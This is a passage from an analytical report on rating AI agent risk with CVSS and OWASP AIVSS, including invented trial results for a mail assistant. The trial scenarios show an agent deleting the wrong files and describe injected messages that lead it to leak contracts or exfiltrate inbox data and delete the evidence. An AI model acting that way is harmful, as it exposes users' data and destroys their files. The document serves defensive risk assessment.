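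Multiplying severity by likelihood can also lead a team to deal with a milder problem before one that could close the company. An action with a severity of 9.8 and a 1% likelihood would score about 0.1, while one with a severity of 4.0 and a 10% likelihood would score 0.4. CVSS scores are closer to ranks than to amounts of harm, so multiplying them by a probability has no clear meaning.

These objections are convincing reasons to keep propensity out of the severity score. But they don't justify ignoring propensity when deciding whether to deploy an agent, because FIRST also warns against using severity alone to assess risk. The severity score also has to reflect the model's capability, since that affects what an attacker can achieve with the tools. The unreliability of general tests is mostly a reason for a company to test its own agent, with its own tools and prompts, instead of relying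 on a developer's figures.

### Severity and propensity side by side

A team can report the two measures separately. Suppose the office worker's company is choosing between two models for the mail assistant and tests each one in two ways. In 300 trials, the mailbox contains a stranger's hidden request for the contracts. In another 300, there is no attacker, and the worker makes a vague request to clean up old documents. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals):

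| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity with all four tools (CVSS 3.1) | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Trials in which the contracts leaked | 3, or 1% (0.2% to 2.9%) | 90, or 30% (25% to 36%) |
| Trials in which the assistant deleted the wrong files | 9, or 3% (1.4% to 5.6%) | 3, or 1% (0.2% to 2.9%) |

Model A is much less likely to obey the stranger, but it may be more likely to delete the wrong files. The company would miss this if it had only the severity score or one overall rate for each model. It needs a separate rate for each kind of harm.

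Likelihood depends on both the model's propensity and how often the situation arises. If ten such messages reach the worker in a year and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with Model A and 97% with Model B. If the worker makes 200 clean-up requests in a year, the company should expect about six wrong deletions with Model A and two with Model B.

With Model B, the company shouldn't let the assistant send mail to outsiders without approval. Model A needs a restriction on send_mail too, because its rate looks tolerable at ten messages a year but a stranger can send hundreds. Even two wrong deletions a year would justify adding a recycle bin.

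The company also has to check that the assistant remains useful, since one that refused every request would leak and delete nothing. Li and colleagues therefore measure whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognised the danger, and whether it completed the legitimate task. They found that agents with safe outcomes often failed to recognise the attack. If Model A ignored the planted request only because it was badly written, its 1% rate might rise with a better-written one.

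Testing can require many runs, especially when the harm is rare. It takes about 43 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 29.2% and 6.3% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 2,300 runs of each for rates of 2% and 1%. In the table, Model A deletes the wrong files three times as often as Model B, but the ranges overlap and the difference could easily be due to chance.

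Even if an assistant passes 300 trials without a failure, the company can conclude only that the true failure rate is probably below 1%. It would need about 4,800 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 1,600, like Astra's in the workplace simulation. Trials with a mail assistant are short and cheap, but trials of long tasks can be expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 for a Zero Energy run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

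The company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or made a major change to the assistant's prompt or tools. It would also need new planted messages from time to time, because attackers improve theirs. A small company therefore probably can't measure propensity for every agent it runs.

Agents that have high severity ratings and can act without approval are a sensible place to start. For the mail assistant, the company could first require approval for every outgoing message and every deletion, and enforce this in the client so that it applies to any model. It would then need to run the tests only if it wanted to remove one of those approval requirements.

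## Whether assessors agree, and whether scores match outcomes

The mail assistant's severity score of 9.1 is useful to its owner only if another analyst would give it roughly the same score (reliability) and if agents with higher scores do more damage when something goes wrong (validity). A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, assessors would all agree on a score based on the number of letters in an agent's name, but it wouldn't show which agents are more dangerous.

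### How often CVSS users disagree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users score security issues under version 3.1. Each person scored four of eight issues from short descriptions. The researchers chose common types of flaw and metrics that experienced users had called contentious, so the results show how much assessors disagree on difficult questions rather than how much they disagree on average.

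The last column below is the chance that two assessors picked at random would give the same answer, calculated from the shares.

| Metric | Flaw | Most common answer | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Each of five flaws | Unchanged, about 60% | 52% |
| User interaction | A malicious script stored in a web page | Required, 58% | 51% |
| User interaction | A malicious script delivered through a link | Required, 76% | 64% |
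| Attack vector | A flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malformed document triggers | Local, about 60% | 52% |
| Attack vector | A flaw in Google Chrome that lets malicious code download unnoticed | Network, about 70% | 58% |

Analysts' ratings of Scope resemble coin tosses, which match half the time, so asking a second analyst adds almost nothing. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Microsoft and NVD disagreed on Scope when they scored EchoLeak, and CVSS version 4.0 still leaves analysts to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

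The stored script raises a similar argument to the mail assistant, because the victim would have visited the page anyway. In its published examples, FIRST scores user interaction as Required because the victim still has to open the page. By analogy, this favours Required when the worker asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, but not when the assistant runs on a schedule.

Assessors also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original issues, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed band, 27 up and 24 down. A general shift in opinion would have moved most of them the same way, so this looks more like noise.

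Participants with more years of CVSS experience were not measurably more accurate. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. On one question about those documents, 57% wrongly answered that the availability metric covers data as well as the operation of the service. An analyst who believes this could score the delete_file tool 9.1 instead of the 7.5 it gets under FIRST's definitions.

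Two of the eight issues weren't vulnerabilities in the usual sense, because neither lets an attacker do damage by itself. One was a missing setting that would have made script attacks harder, and the other was a web server that revealed its version number. The missing setting produced the widest spread of severity ratings, and 15 of the 27 people who scored it twice put it in a different severity band the second time. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing a physical attack vector to force a Low score.

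This result applies most closely to scoring a permission. When there is no flaw to score, the scoring questions fit badly, and an analyst may choose the score first and then look for answers that produce it.

Wunder and colleagues didn't focus on the three impact metrics, because those depend too much on how an organisation uses the software. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to rate impact, compared with 3 to 9 times for each of the metrics in the table. Impact is probably even harder to rate for agent tools, since it depends on the tool's credentials and on what other tools the agent has. A company can help its assessors by giving them a list of those credentials and tools before they start.

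### Four scoring systems and 600 flaws

Even if every analyst applied CVSS in the same way, a company might get a different order of priorities from another system. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Attackers are known to have exploited 13 of them:

| System | What it estimates | Ratings of the 13 exploited flaws |
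|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity | Twelve at 7.0 or above, one between 5 and 6 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | One above 70%, nine below 10%, three not yet scored |
| Exploitability Index | Likelihood of exploitation, from a neural network and the product's history | Six between 7 and 8 out of 10, seven between 4 and 7 |
| SSVC, in the US government's version | How soon to act | All thirteen most urgent if the organisation's stakes are high; five least urgent if they are low |

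The Exploitability Index here comes from academic research. Microsoft publishes a separate rating under the same name.

The four systems' scores hardly matched. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is none), ranged from −0.01 to 0.03 between pairs of systems. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four.

These figures make the conflict look somewhat worse than it is. Kappa measures whether scores fall into the same bins, and EPSS puts nearly every flaw near the bottom of its scale while CVSS puts most near the top. Two systems could therefore rank the flaws in the same order and still get a kappa close to zero. The rankings from CVSS, EPSS and the Exploitability Index were weakly to moderately correlated. The systems also measure different things, so a severe flaw that nobody exploits should score high on CVSS and low on EPSS.

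For the same reason, Koscinski and colleagues are wrong to expect every exploited flaw to have a CVSS score above 9. Exploitation is evidence about likelihood. To test a severity score, researchers would have to compare how much damage the exploited flaws did, and the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws doesn't record that. Twelve of the thirteen exploited flaws scored 7.0 or above, but so did more than half of all 600 flaws, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

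The evidence against EPSS has a similar gap. Of 1,226 flaws in the catalogue, fewer than 20% ever had a predicted probability of exploitation above 50% before they were listed. But a 5% forecast is accurate if about 5% of all the flaws given that forecast are exploited, and a researcher can't check this by looking only at exploited flaws.

The finding about ties may matter most to a team ranking fifty agents. Anyone who asked for the 20 flaws with the highest CVSS scores would get 198, because so many have the same score as the twentieth.

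### Which agent traits assessors would rate differently

AIVSS adds ten ratings to the CVSS answers, and assessors can disagree on each one. Some should cause little disagreement, because an assessor can usually find out from an agent's configuration whether its memory lasts between sessions or how many other agents it works with.

Opacity looks much harder to score consistently. OWASP's rubric gives 0.5 for "black box" reasoning and 1 for an inability to trace why the agent acted. In a language model these are nearly the same thing, so an assessor could defend either score for almost any agent. All ten worked examples get a 1, for reasons that have little in common. In one, nobody can trace why the agent chose a tool. In another, an attacker has disguised a software library, and in a third, a deepfake is designed to fool its victim.

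Non-determinism is hard to score because assessors must decide what has to vary. OWASP counts the agent's choice of tools in one example, the conditions that activate a hidden backdoor in another, and the victim's reactions in a third. The water plant's agent gets only 0.5, partly because its physical commands are predictable once issued. By that reasoning, the mail assistant might also get 0.5, since delete_file always deletes the file it is given.

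On context, the rubric contrasts a narrow signal, such as one user's location, with broad signals from the surroundings. One user's whole mailbox could count as either.

Disagreements on these three factors barely affect a severe flaw's score, because AIVSS adds so little to a high CVSS score, but they matter for mild flaws. OWASP gave the goal manipulation example 1 each for opacity, non-determinism and context. If a second assessor gave 0.5 for each, the example's score would fall from 7.1 (High) to 5.9 (Medium).

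OWASP reports no test of whether assessors agree on the ten factors. Aviv and colleagues found close agreement with version 0.5, but some of it may be due to chance. Few of their threats reached the High band, and assessors who often chose the same common band would often match. A better test would give several assessors the same agents and flaws, keep them from conferring, and report agreement on each factor separately.

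### What AIVSS contributors fear most

In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to the project to rank its ten core risks by severity. It doesn't give the number of respondents. The table sets their ranking beside the final score of each risk's worked example:

| Position in the survey | Risks and their worked AIVSS scores |
|---|---|
| Highest | Access control violation (9.7) |
| Close behind | Critical systems interaction (9.2), goal manipulation (7.1) |
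| Upper middle | Orchestration exploitation (10.0), tool misuse (9.9), memory manipulation (8.9) |
| Middle | Supply chain (9.7), identity impersonation (9.3) |
| Lowest | Cascading failures (9.4), untraceability (8.3) |

The rank correlation between the survey and the scores is about 0.03 if the risks in each row count as tied, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Survey contributors ranked goal manipulation near the top, but its example has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but its example scores higher than five others.

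The worked scores fit a different ranking better, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. OWASP lists the ten risks in what it calls descending order of expert-assessed severity, with tool misuse first, cascading failures third and goal manipulation last. The document therefore contains two contradictory expert rankings, and it doesn't explain how the experts behind the first list reached their view. Ten risks are also too few for either correlation to be precise.

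The mismatch with the survey doesn't prove the formula wrong, because one scenario can't represent a whole class of risk. OWASP scored goal manipulation using an assistant with no relevant tools that only gives inaccurate answers. Elsewhere, under the same heading, it describes an email that makes an agent search an inbox, reply with sensitive information and delete the evidence. The attack on the mail assistant also belongs in this class, and CVSS 4.0 alone can put it in the Critical band.

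Contributors may have had attacks like these in mind. They may also have ranked cascading failures low because they follow from an earlier failure, which is how OWASP interprets the contributors' comments. OWASP could test the formula more fairly by scoring several scenarios for each risk, from mild to severe, and comparing the ranges.

In the survey, the average positions of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a sign that agent risks are closely linked and as support for a weighted formula, although its ten factors all carry equal weight. But if contributors ranked the risks, the narrow spread would mean that they often disagreed about the order, because full agreement would have produced averages covering the whole range. If they instead rated the severity of each risk separately, the spread might only mean that they considered all ten serious.

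The survey compares opinions with scores that also rest on opinion. Its respondents helped to build the system, and none of their answers records what an agent did, although OWASP calls the survey "an external validation signal".

### Tracing the effects of a flaw through an agent

Tests on running software come closer to outcomes. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, studied 52 cases of known flaws in the open-source software that agents depend on. For each one, they built an input that would trigger the flaw, ran a complete agent task and traced how far the effect travelled. They found a security effect in 51 cases:

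| Furthest point the effect reached | Cases | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The running software | 4 | The tool's result contains no trace of the effect |
| The tool's result | 15 | The host, the application that runs the agent, removes or loses the trace before the model sees it |
| What the model sees | 32 | The model can use the information or pass it on |

In nine of the fifteen middle cases, the host had redacted text or fields. In the other six, it had converted an image or attachment into a form that no longer carried the effect.

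Suppose search_drive has a flaw that lets it open files outside its permitted folder. The model could email the contents of those files to a stranger if the host passes them on, but not if the host strips them from the result. The flaw and its CVSS base score are the same either way. This suggests that one flaw can do more harm in one agent than in another. That is an inference from these mechanisms, but it is consistent with tests that Ji and colleagues ran on five hosts, where some effects stayed in the underlying software and others reached the model.

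This supports OWASP's premise that an agent's design changes the effect of a flaw, but not its choice of ten factors, because none of them covers what the host removes from a tool's result. An analyst could record this removal only as a mitigation.

How far a flaw's effects spread is also a poor measure of harm, because a flaw that destroys files does damage even if none of its effects reach the model. The researchers built inputs to trigger each flaw, so 51 out of 52 is not an estimate of how often flaws cause trouble in ordinary use.

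### Adding and multiplying ranks

An analyst who fills in AIVSS supplies only an order: a trait is absent, partial or full. The formula then treats these labels as quantities. No evidence shows that a partial trait is exactly half as dangerous as a full one, and a different number for "partial" can reverse the result. The table compares two invented agents with the same flaw, which has a CVSS score of 5.3, under the default settings:

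| Value given to "partial" | Agent A, all ten traits partial | Agent B, four traits full and six absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in AIVSS | 7.6, High | 7.1, High |
| 0.25 | 6.4, Medium | 7.1, High |

Both values respect the order of the labels, yet Agent A is the more dangerous under one and the less dangerous under the other.

CVSS has faced similar criticism for years. In 2018, Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that its formula lacked empirical or theoretical justification. According to Wunder and colleagues, Spring's group also objected to companies using the base score directly as a measure of risk. FIRST partly addressed the first complaint in version 4.0 by replacing the old impact formula with a ranking based on expert comparisons. AIVSS reintroduces the problem by subtracting that rank from 10 and multiplying the difference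 by the sum of ten more ranks.

OWASP acknowledges that an increase from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same change in harm as an increase from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users never to average scores and to compare severity bands instead of decimals. By this rule, 9.4 and 9.7 are equivalent, but 6.8 and 7.2 differ meaningfully because they fall in different bands.

The ban on averaging is sound, but the advice on bands only hides the problem. Two scores 0.4 points apart can fall in different bands, while 7.0 and 8.9, which are 1.9 points apart, fall in the same one. The bands also depend on the same arithmetic, so Agent A can move from High to Medium without any change to the agent.

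Defenders of scoring can reply that triage needs only a rough order. Most CVSS users in Wunder and colleagues' study took this view. They knew that scores differ between assessors but still found the system useful, and one described it as "rough guidance". Another wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

The arithmetic is also reliable in clear cases. If two agents have the same flaw and one rates at least as high as the other on every trait, its total will be at least as high, whatever numbers are assigned to the labels. The choice of numbers can reverse the ranking only when each agent rates worse than the other on some trait, as with Agents A and B.

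This is a good defence of using scores to decide which agents to examine first, because a mistake there wastes some time and a later review can correct it. The defence is weak for a company that approves every agent scoring below 7.0, because the same assessor might put the same agent on the other side of that cut-off nine months later.

### What it would take to calibrate a score

Koscinski and colleagues regard the lack of data on actual severity as a major obstacle to better scoring, and call for records of what exploitation did to the organisations affected. For agents, a useful record would include:

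| Data | Reason |
|---|---|
| The score and every answer behind it, fixed before any incident | Assessors who know the outcome may adjust their answers to fit |
| The model, tools, permissions and defences at the time | Any of them could explain the outcome |
| The loss, such as files destroyed, records exposed, money spent and hours needed to recover | Severity concerns the size of the harm |
| Agents that had no incident, and how long they ran | Without them, nobody can calculate how often incidents happen |

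A collection of incidents alone, like the 6,639 behind the 2026 top-ten list for language-model applications, lacks the last item.

A researcher would need about 90 incidents with recorded losses to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest rank correlation of 0.3 between score and size of loss. Testing whether higher-scored agents have incidents more often takes far more data. If 2% of agents rated Medium and 4% of those rated High had an incident each year, the researcher would have to follow about 1,140 agents in each band for a year. A company with fifty agents would have to pool its records with other companies.

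Acting on the scores would distort any comparison between scores and outcomes. A team that sees a 9.1 will probably restrict the agent, which may then cause less trouble than one that scored 6.0 and kept all its permissions. The 9.1 would then look like a poor predictor because the team had used it to prevent trouble. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording when each restriction began and scoring the agent again afterwards.

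Controlled tests could provide some of the data sooner. OSCAR, a tool by Ji and colleagues, runs the vulnerable and repaired versions of a program under the same conditions to trace differences between the runs to the flaw. It was 96% accurate at recognising whether a flaw had an effect, and correctly located the furthest point reached in 24 of 28 cases. A laboratory could introduce the same flaw into several agents, fill their mailboxes and drives with dummy files, and count what leaks or disappears. It could then check whether the agents with higher AIVSS scores lose more.
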